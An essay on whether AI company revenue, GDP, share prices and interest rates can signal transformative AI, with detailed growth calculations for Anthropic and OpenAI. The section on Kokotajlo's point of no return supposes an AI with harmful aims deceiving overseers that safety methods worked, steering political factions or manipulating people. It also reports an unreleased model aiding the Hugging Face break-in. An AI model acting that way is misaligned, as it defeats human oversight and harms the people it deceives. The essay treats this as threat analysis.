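Narayanan and Kapoor think people often confuse progress in AI methods with progress in useful products, and both with adoption. A laboratory can produce a better model in months. A company then has to build something reliable with it, and customers have to change how they work, often under laws and professional rules that also change slowly. They expect people to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

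The dispute is partly about speed. If AI changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did but took 60 years, it would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI but not Cotra's, because growth would never rise tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept very high AI revenue, provided it grows at a pace firms and institutions could manage.

Fast growth in one kind of work, such as programming, is also compatible with this view, because programmers can test AI's output immediately and use it without reorganising a large institution. Quick adoption in medicine or law would be harder to reconcile with it, because mistakes there have serious consequences and the rules are strict.

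### How much revenue the view can absorb

Bouchard offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would be below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. Anthropic had a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, and would have to keep growing by about 14% a month, as it did in October, to reach $200 billion by then. Even if Bouchard lost, narrow AI could plausibly earn that much, which is less than a third of Walmart's revenue.

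Revenue of $1 trillion would also be consistent with this view, if Josh You is right about smartphones and the internet. If software makes up 2% of the world economy, the same share as in the United States, it is worth about $2.4 trillion a year. AI could earn that by replacing existing software, without doing any work that people do now.

To earn more than that, AI companies would probably have to take in money that now goes to workers, or sell a lot of work that nobody buys today. An ordinary technology could still earn this much if employers everywhere came to spend as heavily on AI tools as SemiAnalysis does. But the software industry took about half a century to reach its present size, and firms would need time to reorganise around such expensive tools.

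Fast growth would therefore be stronger evidence against the view than a high total. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 21% a year, it would reach $2.4 trillion in the early 2040s, which would not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor or most of the economists. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in early 2031, just over eight years after ChatGPT's launch. Defenders of the view could still say that AI had replaced software unusually quickly. They would find it much harder to explain $10 trillion by the end of 2030, which would require revenue to almost triple every year. AI companies' revenue would then equal about 8% of today's world output before most firms had been through even one of the slow reorganisations that the view relies on.

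## The view that economic totals show transformative AI too late or not at all

AI revenue of $10 trillion would convince most people that AI was transforming the economy, but by then it might be too late for the knowledge to be of use. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, made this objection about world output. He had several common uses of growth figures in mind:

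- Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster;
- a test from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who says AI is taking off slowly if world output doubles in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year;
- David Roodman's growth model, a curve fitted to thousands of years of world output;
- the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising growth.

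World output becomes infinite in 2047 on the median path of Roodman's model. In *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo measured the chart and found that output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which would put transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, around 2037. He advises against using that date. Growth since 1970 has been slower than the model predicts, so each new decade of data moves the predicted explosion later. He thinks the model is useful mainly for answering the claim that explosive growth would contradict all of history.

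### The point of no return

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day, and it could come well before any obvious disaster.

Faster growth and the loss of control would both result from what AI can do. But they may require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay, so there is no particular reason for them to arrive together. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they probably will. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, which treats an effect as the cause.

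He gives several reasons why people could lose control first:

- To raise world growth, AI has to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs. A single AI that costs $1 million a day to run could still direct a political faction.
- New products need factories and testing, and they have to compete with established firms. Politics and war can move faster.
- An AI with harmful aims might only need to persuade the people in charge that their safety methods had worked.
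- Destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo thought that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up the world economy.

Regulation could also delay growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI out of areas like housing and medicine until it is powerful enough to disrupt politics. If so, very capable AI could exist for years without making most people richer.

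One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take control, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo replies that useful AI would not noticeably speed up growth until it had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks it could well have the abilities needed to take control by then. But AI companies can earn a lot of money long before that point, as they have since 2020. His reply defends his argument about growth, but it doesn't show that revenue would come too late.

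He is also addressing a different question from the one most growth forecasters ask. Someone who only wants to know when the economy will change has little reason to object that economic growth is a late sign. The objection matters to people who watch growth because they want time to prepare for the risks, and how much it matters depends on how likely they think a loss of control is.

### Conquest before growth

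Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as an example. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output still appeared to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't increase much until around 1850. Someone who relied on faster world growth as the sign of European dominance would have recognized it more than a century late.

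A critic answered with population figures for individual countries. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year in the centuries before 1700. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. On these figures, an observer in 1700 could already have seen that something unusual was happening in Britain.

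Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first. He also accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, though he still expects a gap between the loss of control and faster growth. Today the relevant country would be the United States, where growth is still about 2% a year.

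Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, gave Kokotajlo a further reason to expect a delay. He quoted a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which says that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer forced firms into costly reorganisation. Such a technology may at first reduce output and employment. Growth figures might therefore look worse than usual just as AI was becoming important.

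### How much warning growth would give

Christiano expects growth to give more warning than Kokotajlo does. He argues that people will have AI that can raise growth to perhaps 50% a year before anyone has AI that can double world output in a year, and that the gap will probably last years. In the full version of his test, which AI Impacts quotes, he also expects output to double in eight years before it doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

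*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on total economic output until just before it took over most of the economy. A small part of the economy can grow very quickly without noticeably changing GDP.

One reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates when this would happen. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI output rises from 100% of human output to 300%. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the economy. Ordinary growth supplies the rest, so Christiano's test is just met.

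The table shows growth in the years before the economy doubles, with human output held constant.

| Year | AI output triples each year | AI output rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Three years before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 1.1% |
| One year before | 50% | 11% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |

With tripling, growth reaches Cotra's threshold of 20–30% two years before the economy doubles. With a tenfold increase, growth goes from 11% to 100% and skips her threshold. Kokotajlo describes a similar case, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%.

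The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.6-fold in 2025. If AI output grew that fast until it rivalled human output, it would enlarge the economy by only about 38% in the four years before output doubled in a single year, and Christiano's test would fail. Revenue is not output, though, and few people expect growth of 4.6x a year to last that long. The model also leaves out the weak links that Jones describes. If the economy still needed a lot of slow human work, output might never double in a year.

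### How GDP can miss a large change

Growth figures could also be misleading because of how statisticians adjust for inflation. They value each year's output at the same set of prices. The result, real GDP, depends heavily on which prices they use when some goods have become much cheaper. John Wentworth argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that this makes real GDP a poor guide to sudden changes in technology.

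Suppose an economy produces only translations and haircuts, 100 of each in the first year, at $10 apiece. Every year, AI cuts the price of a translation by 99%, and people order ten times as many. The price and number of haircuts stay the same.

| Year | Translations | Price of each | Share of all spending | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 | 50% | |
| 2 | 1,000 | $0.10 | 9% | 145% |
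| 3 | 10,000 | $0.001 | 1% | 35% |
| 4 | 100,000 | $0.00001 | 0.1% | 4% |

The number of translations rises tenfold every year, but its effect on growth falls from 145% to 4%. Translations have become so cheap that they hardly count in the total, which now consists almost entirely of haircuts. An economist who saw 4% growth in year 4 would have no reason to suspect that AI was doing ten times as much work as the year before.

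The growth column uses the method of American statisticians, who calculate each year's growth at the previous year's prices and again at the current year's prices, then take the geometric mean. For year 2, the two results are 450% and 9%. The statisticians then link the yearly figures together, which economists call chaining. Chained real GDP rises about 3.5-fold over the whole period. It would rise 500-fold at year 1 prices and by only 0.1% at year 4 prices.

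Until 1996, the American statistical agency used the prices of one fixed year. A commenter on *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* quotes a 1995 article on the change, which says the "spectacular fall in computer prices" had made fixed prices a more urgent problem. Chaining avoids the most extreme results, but as the table shows, it still gives less and less weight to whatever is becoming cheap.

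Several commenters think this is how it should be. People presumably had important contracts translated first, and the hundred-thousandth translation may be of a holiday menu, which benefits them much less. Over a short period, real GDP growth is a reasonable measure of how much better off people have become. Wentworth largely accepts this, but says the benefit to consumers isn't what matters for forecasting AI.

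He would rather use the prices of an earlier year, to show how strange the present would look to someone from that time. But those prices don't measure what AI can do either. If somebody found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output at the old price of caviar would soar, although life would hardly have changed.

GDP also leaves out consumer surplus. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of good health. The pill would add a lot to GDP if it started out expensive and gradually became cheaper. If it were almost free from the start, it would add very little and would destroy much of the existing healthcare industry, so GDP might fall. AI that gave everyone excellent medical or legal advice for a few cents could have the same effect.

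Economists can estimate consumer surplus, but it takes a lot of work. One commenter cites a well-known 2002 paper by Petrin on how much people gained from the invention of the minivan, and thinks it would be hopeless to repeat that for every product every year. Some activity might also involve no payment for statisticians to count. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that an AI with harmful aims could manipulate people into helping it without paying them.

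### Kokotajlo's use of revenue in 2026

Kokotajlo now uses the leading AI company's revenue as one of three ways to forecast the automated coder. This mostly fits his view in 2020, when he criticized the use of world output, which changes only after firms everywhere have put AI to use. One company's revenue changes much sooner, and he already preferred the market value of the leading AI projects to GDP. He is also forecasting what AI will be able to do inside an AI company, and AI could gain those abilities while the world economy is still growing at 3% a year.

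The two positions conflict in one respect, because the revenue method works only if companies keep selling AI roughly in line with what it can do. In some of Kokotajlo's 2020 scenarios, superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, or human-level AI costs too much for most customers. Forecasts based on revenue would then put the automated coder too late.

Lifland and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each method a weight, so revenue alone doesn't determine the forecast. Their forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, but a company could do that and still sell less of it.

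### Models that companies use themselves or keep back

AI companies have to divide their computing power between serving customers and developing better models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel expects the share that serves customers, now about 40%, to fall. He argues that as models improve, companies will gain more by using them for AI research than by selling access to them.

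Dwarkesh's example in the same conversation shows how much revenue this could cost. Suppose a company has 20 gigawatts of computing and could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt. If it moves another 10% of its computing from customers to research, it gives up $200 billion a year in revenue, even though its models are as good as before.

Dylan Patel thinks the shift of computing toward research began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was adding more computing each month, but its revenue was no longer rising by larger and larger amounts, so he concluded that more of the new computing was going to research. He may be right, but weaker demand or price cuts would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic did cut its prices that summer.

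Safety concerns have also led companies to limit what they sell. GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, so most customers can't buy this improved ability.

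A Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, says that a research model OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in July's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. That model had earned nothing from customers, yet it could help compromise another company's systems.

Dylan Patel says that Anthropic has kept one model off the market, and that many people believe it is the next version of Mythos. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training of models meant for release. According to Стандарт, OpenAI is prepared to slow development again if it can't keep its models safe and under control.

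A company may hold back a model without using it heavily in private. In August, before Astra's release, Dylan Patel said OpenAI had not widely deployed it internally. The delay can also be short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on launch day and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

A rough calculation suggests how far revenue might understate what a company's AI can do. Suppose its best model is always six months ahead of what it sells, and its revenue grows 4.6x a year entirely because models improve. Selling the best model would then roughly double the company's revenue. If the company had also cut the share of its computing that serves customers from 40% to 20%, reversing the cut would double revenue again.

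Together, these would reduce revenue to about a quarter of what it could be, which is far too little to explain the 300-fold gap between revenue and the value of knowledge work. For a forecaster like Larsen, who extrapolates revenue to a target, a factor of four shifts the date by about a year. The error would be larger if AI began to speed up AI research, because more progress would then happen in six months.

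When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, though the company didn't officially claim this. At the end of the launch month, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, or one eight-hundredth of Anthropic's estimate for the value of knowledge work. By Dwarkesh's argument, this is evidence against Brockman's view, but it is weak evidence because Astra had been on sale for less than a month.

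### Why near-human AI would probably leave a trace

A company with near-human AI would have strong reasons to sell some of the AI's work, mainly to pay for the large amount of computing that AI research needs. Dylan Patel says that AI companies used to rely on investors but now fund more and more of their growth from revenue. At Anthropic's best rates, $10 of computing used for customers brings in about $50, most of which Anthropic can spend on training.

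A company that stopped selling its best models would lose this advantage. Its rivals could outbid it for chips, and customers could move to cheaper models that were now almost as good. To avoid this, all the frontier companies would have to hold back their best models at once, by agreement or because governments forced them to. That makes secrecy more plausible in Kokotajlo's rivalry between superpowers than in an ordinary market.

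Even if a company sold only a small share of its AI labor, the revenue would be hard to miss. Dwarkesh guesses that one gigawatt could run a million AI workers. If so, a company with five gigawatts could keep four for itself and sell the work of a million. At $100,000 a year per worker, those sales would bring in $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's latest run rate.

Christiano remained unconvinced by Kokotajlo's essay for a related reason. He expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation of them and speed up the economy before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but didn't change his mind.

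A company could operate without sales for a while if investors or a government paid for its computing. Dylan Patel expects the world to spend about $2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, while AI companies' revenue will be only hundreds of billions, so outside funding already pays for most of the construction. But lenders and data centre owners provide that funding because they expect the AI companies to have sales later. The construction would also appear in economic statistics even if the models weren't for sale.

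Near-human AI is therefore unlikely to exist for many years without leaving an economic trace, though a delay of months is much easier to imagine. Dylan Patel suggests that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, Anthropic might keep its best model six months ahead of anything it sold, and in that time the public would see only two sets of quarterly accounts.

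## Whether the revenue growth can last

These views differ first on how long AI revenue can keep multiplying. Larsen's dates require tenfold growth every year until the end of 2028. Most of the sceptical forecasts require growth to fall fairly soon to about 20% a year, which is normal for a large technology company.

### Companies that grew this fast before

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $13 billion that year to about $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown so quickly from such a size. In the past fifty years, seven American companies went from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in less than a decade, typically growing about 30% a year. Tesla and Meta were the fastest of the seven, at seven years. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance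 took five years.

Doubling in a single year is also rare for a company with more than $10 billion in revenue. Epoch AI found only three that had done it without relying on mergers: Gilead in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, Cheniere Energy in 2022 when gas prices jumped, and Nvidia twice. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and declined over the next two years. The list may be incomplete, because Epoch AI had no full database of company accounts and relied largely on AI models to suggest candidates.

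Anthropic has already grown faster than any company on the list. Its run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion at the end of October, nearly the full increase that took Tesla and Meta seven years. Booked revenue is a stricter measure, but it will still reach about $53 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2025, if the fourth quarter only matches October's pace. OpenAI now expects to pass $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than in the projection that Epoch AI thought it would probably miss. A revenue forecast made in 2025 from the history of other companies would have been far too low.

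In the discussion of Larsen's argument, one participant pointed to two companies whose growth surged during the pandemic and soon collapsed. Zoom's revenue briefly doubled every quarter from a run rate of over $1 billion, and Moderna's rose 2.5-fold in one quarter of 2021 from a run rate of $7 billion. Another participant replied that the pandemic had created a temporary need for video calls and vaccines, whereas Anthropic had made its product better.

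This is a good reason to doubt that AI revenue will fall as Moderna's did, but it is less useful for predicting further growth. Zoom kept most of its new revenue after the pandemic and still stopped growing quickly, because most people who wanted video calls already had them. AI revenue growth could slow for the same reason once most programmers have a coding agent.

Nvidia is the most encouraging precedent. Its revenue took eight years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, but nearly all of that growth came in the last two years of the period, and revenue has doubled every year since. However, Nvidia grew by selling chips for AI, so its record isn't independent evidence about whether an AI boom can last. Doubling every year is also far slower than the growth Larsen's argument requires.

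### The slowdown in the third quarter

Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's figures for Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth in 2026, which were 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. If each rate continued for a year, revenue would grow by a factor of 29, 35 and 4.6 respectively.

Larsen's trend of tenfold growth a year requires 78% growth a quarter, and Anthropic's third-quarter growth was well below that. It was just below the 50–63% a quarter required for the 5–7x annual growth that the AI Futures Project assumes.

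Press reports often give year-over-year growth instead, which was 1,127% for third-quarter revenue. That figure is slow to show a change in growth, because three of the four quarters it covers came before the slowdown. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, the yearly figure would not fall to 360% until the second quarter of 2027.

Anthropic's price cuts caused part of the slowdown. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been $600 million higher, at $17.6 billion, up 52% on the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow 5.3x in a year, which is within the AI Futures Project's range but far below tenfold.

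Anthropic may also have been short of computing capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* adds that the company turned to short-term deals for $5 billion of capacity, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. A company with too few customers would be unlikely to pay extra for capacity. If the shortage held back revenue, growth could pick up when more data centres open.

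The months since provide little evidence about whether the growth can last. Growth recovered to 14% in October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an automated stock alert from late November, mentions an unnamed analyst who puts the run rate near $90 billion. That would put November's growth at about 11%, or 3.5x a year, but the analyst's estimate is weak evidence.

### How quickly growth rates usually fall

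As a rule of thumb, a software firm's growth rate falls by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles. Erdil assumes that Nvidia's growth rate will fall by about 30% per doubling, close to the low end of that range.

To apply the rule to Anthropic, start with its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year and a growth rate of 360%, which is the same as 4.6x. Keep the growth rate fixed until revenue has doubled, then cut it and repeat. Each doubling takes:

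time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

The first doubling takes 0.45 years. The second takes 0.57 years if the annual growth rate has fallen by a third, to 240%, or 0.67 years if it has halved, to 180%. The table shows the total time in each case.

| Revenue reached | Years if the growth rate falls by a third per doubling | Years if it halves |
|---|---|---|
| $136 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $272 billion | 1.0 | 1.1 |
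| $544 billion | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| $1.1 trillion | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| $2.2 trillion | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| $4.4 trillion | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| $8.7 trillion | 8.3 | 26.7 |

Seven doublings would bring revenue to about $9 trillion. At a constant 4.6x a year, they would take just over three years. They would take about 8 years if the growth rate fell by a third with each doubling, and about 27 years if it halved. The last two figures are somewhat too short because the calculation holds the rate fixed within each doubling. If the rate instead fell smoothly as revenue rose, they would be about 10 and 38 years.

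Both versions bring Anthropic to $1 trillion by autumn 2030. You and Bye expect that if models and revenue keep improving quickly, and the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. The two versions differ much more over the last three doublings, which take less than six years in one and more than 22 in the other. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the first trillion and still have very little idea when revenue will reach $9 trillion.

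The rule has also predicted AI companies' growth poorly so far. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $6.5 billion, which had grown by about 210% over the previous year. The gentler version of the rule would have predicted about $30 billion for August 2026. The actual figure was $105 billion, because growth sped up when coding agents became widely useful.

You and Bye describe this kind of growth as a series of stacked S-curves. Sales of one product rise quickly and level off, and then a better product starts another rise. They suggest the next rise might come from AI that can carry out large projects, or AI that automates office work outside programming.

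Another product that raised growth as much as coding agents did would make a large difference. Suppose growth slows for three doublings, a new product restores the rate to 360%, and growth then slows again in the same way. Anthropic would reach $9 trillion in about four and a half years instead of 8 under the gentler slowdown, and in a little over six years instead of 27 under the harsher one. So the date depends less on how quickly growth fades after each success than on how many more successes there will be, which can't be determined from the accounts of past quarters.

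### Revenue per unit of computing

AI companies need chips to serve each customer, which limits how fast they can grow:

revenue growth = growth in computing × growth in revenue per unit of computing

If Anthropic's computing triples in a year and its revenue rises tenfold, revenue per unit of computing has to rise 3.3-fold. Two such years require an 11-fold rise, and three require a 37-fold rise.

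Anthropic has had one such year. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in August that its second-quarter revenue was at least 14 times that of a year earlier. According to the later prospectus, the increase was 1,368%, while computing costs rose by 300%, so revenue per dollar spent on computing rose about 3.7-fold.

The table shows this ratio over a longer period. The half-year figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and the computing cost for 2025 comes from Asianet Newsable.

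| Period | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

The ratio of revenue to spending on computing more than tripled in a year, then fell slightly in the third quarter. Price cuts and expensive short-term capacity probably explain the fall, so it may be temporary. But if the ratio stays flat, revenue can grow only as fast as spending on computing.

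Costs are also an imperfect measure of computing. New chips do more work for each dollar, so Anthropic's computing probably grew more than its costs did, and its revenue per unit of computing grew less than the table suggests.

To increase its revenue tenfold in another year while only tripling its spending on computing, Anthropic would have to earn about $5.70 per dollar spent on computing. It could get part of the way by using more of its computing for customers and less for research. If it now uses 40% for customers, the usual proportion according to Dylan Patel, using all of it would raise revenue 2.5-fold, but it could do that only once and would have to stop developing new models. The rest would have to come from models that do more valuable work on each chip, or from running the same models more cheaply.

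Anthropic has committed to pay about $70 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, nearly all of it for computing. At $1.71 of revenue per dollar of computing costs, that would support revenue of about $120 billion, or 1.8 times the third-quarter pace. The payments may not match the costs Anthropic books in that year, and it will probably buy more capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash and similar assets even before it sold shares to the public. It can therefore afford more, but finding suppliers with spare capacity will be harder.

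On these figures, Anthropic could double or triple its revenue in the next year without earning much more from each chip. Tenfold growth would require another large jump in what customers pay for the same amount of computing.

### Cheaper models and customers' budgets

Competition could push that payment down. If 40% of Anthropic's computing serves customers, the company earns about $4.30 for each dollar of that computing. A rival with an equally good model could charge half as much and still more than cover its computing costs.

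The most likely rivals on price are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France all publish such models. Anthropic has warned that they could put pressure on its prices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Business customers were already complaining about the cost of AI in June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports. One person Axios quoted said that some open models were just as good without the price.

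Price competition had done little damage by September. Anthropic's price cuts took about 3% off its third-quarter revenue. But if prices halved every year, customers would have to use 20 times as much each year for revenue to grow tenfold annually.

Some of the revenue may come from sales that help competitors. Other developers buy access to Anthropic's models and use the answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice, which would lose it some sales now but might protect its prices later.

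Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers, whose spending rose about ninefold in a year. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, according to Financial Express.

Existing customers can't keep raising their spending at that rate for long. A firm whose spending on Claude rose from the equivalent of 1% of its payroll last year to 9% this year would reach 81% after another ninefold rise. SemiAnalysis already spends over 25%, so a fourfold rise would have it paying more for Claude than for its staff.

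Most firms probably spend far less than 9%, so they have room for perhaps one or two more such rises. After that, Anthropic would need many more customers, or AI that lets firms employ fewer people and spend the saved wages on AI. Dwarkesh would accept revenue from those saved wages as a sign of something close to AGI.

### What Anthropic's share price implies

A few years ago, people who doubted short timelines often asked why markets weren't reacting if AGI was so close. One reader of Larsen's argument thinks market prices now point towards AGI and the doubters call it a bubble. Anthropic's listing on November 19 made this easier to check, because outsiders can now compare a public share price with audited revenue.

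Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. That valuation includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reports that at $87.28 a share, the company was worth $1.6 trillion with those shares and $1.2 trillion without them.

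Forty times sales is a very high price, but it doesn't require anything like Larsen's growth. Suppose buyers at $83 want a return of 10% a year. In ten years, the company has to be worth:

$1.5 trillion × 1.10^10 = $3.9 trillion

If Anthropic is by then a mature business that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors pay 20 times profit for it, it will be worth five times its annual revenue. It would therefore need revenue of about $780 billion, which means growing by an average of 28% a year from the third-quarter pace. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions an unnamed analysis, based on the higher share price in early December, that put the revenue needed at a similar level, roughly $1 trillion within a decade.

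The gentler version of the decay model passes $780 billion in just over two years, and the harsher one in a little over three. Investors therefore seem to expect growth to slow much sooner than a software firm's usually does, expect thin profits, or see a considerable chance that the company fails. The price isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Anthropic seems to expect much slower growth. Nairametrics' *Anthropic’s revenue surges 1,360% to $11.5 billion as IPO looms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company was projecting revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. Reaching that from the third-quarter pace would take growth of about 75% a year. The harsher version of the decay model gives about $440 billion for the middle of 2028, and Larsen's trend gives nearly $4 trillion for the whole year. The projection deserves weight because Anthropic knows its customers and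 computing contracts better than outsiders do. But a company about to sell shares has good reason to forecast less than it hopes for, and Anthropic has repeatedly grown faster than it planned.

The share price has moved too much to be a precise guide. It reached $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 on November 25 and rose to a record $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Taken literally, the calculation above would mean that this 65% rise in eight days reflected a 65% increase in investors' forecast of Anthropic's 2036 revenue, although the company published no new accounts in that time.

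The fall in November affected AI shares generally. Investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off soon enough, and some worried about political opposition to building them and about a change of leadership at Nvidia. Shares also often do poorly in the first weeks after a large listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* points out that Facebook fell below its offer price after two trading days and later became one of the most valuable companies in the market. Neither the fall nor the recovery in Anthropic's share price is much evidence about how fast its revenue will grow.

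### Interest rates as evidence

Share prices depend on how well particular companies do. AI could transform the economy while Anthropic loses to its competitors, or while customers get nearly all of the benefit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that avoids this problem by using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer savers a higher rate. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone, because there is no point in saving for a future they won't see. A simple textbook version is:

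real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth were at Cotra's threshold of 20–30%, the rate would be 21–31%. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it.

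Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI close to certain, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that in thirty years everyone will be either dead or so rich that an extra $100 is worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is useless to them in those cases, so they will pay about 10% less for it. This raises the bond's yield, its yearly return, by only about 0.35 percentage points, because the discount is spread over thirty years. Even a 50% chance would raise it by only 2.3 points. Many other things move yields by a third of a point, so it would be very hard to tell from yields whether investors see a 10% chance or none.

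One way around this difficulty is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American government bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on 10- to 30-year bonds typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields should have risen if the releases made transformative AI seem closer.

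The obvious reading of the falls in yields is that the AI models disappointed investors. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) said that in a simple economic model, the falls meant lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or both. The second explanation is hard to believe as the main one, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points in a 30-year yield would mean that the chance of such an outcome fell by about 3 percentage points. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* counts 17 releases in the 2025 study, so the total fall would be about 50 points, unless the chance rose again between releases.

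The 2026 version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), makes that reading even less likely. It extended the test to 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as judged by a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

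That requires a reason why good news about AI would lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This could plausibly happen if the gains are very unequal, because workers who fear that AI will take their wages may save more and put the money into safe bonds, even while the economy grows quickly.

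If Maresca's model is right, low rates are not evidence against transformative AI. But falling rates would not be strong evidence for it either, since bad economic news also lowers them. Rising rates are just as ambiguous, because heavy borrowing can raise them whatever people expect AI to do. Rates were rising in November 2026, when AI companies and their suppliers were spending enormous sums on data centres.

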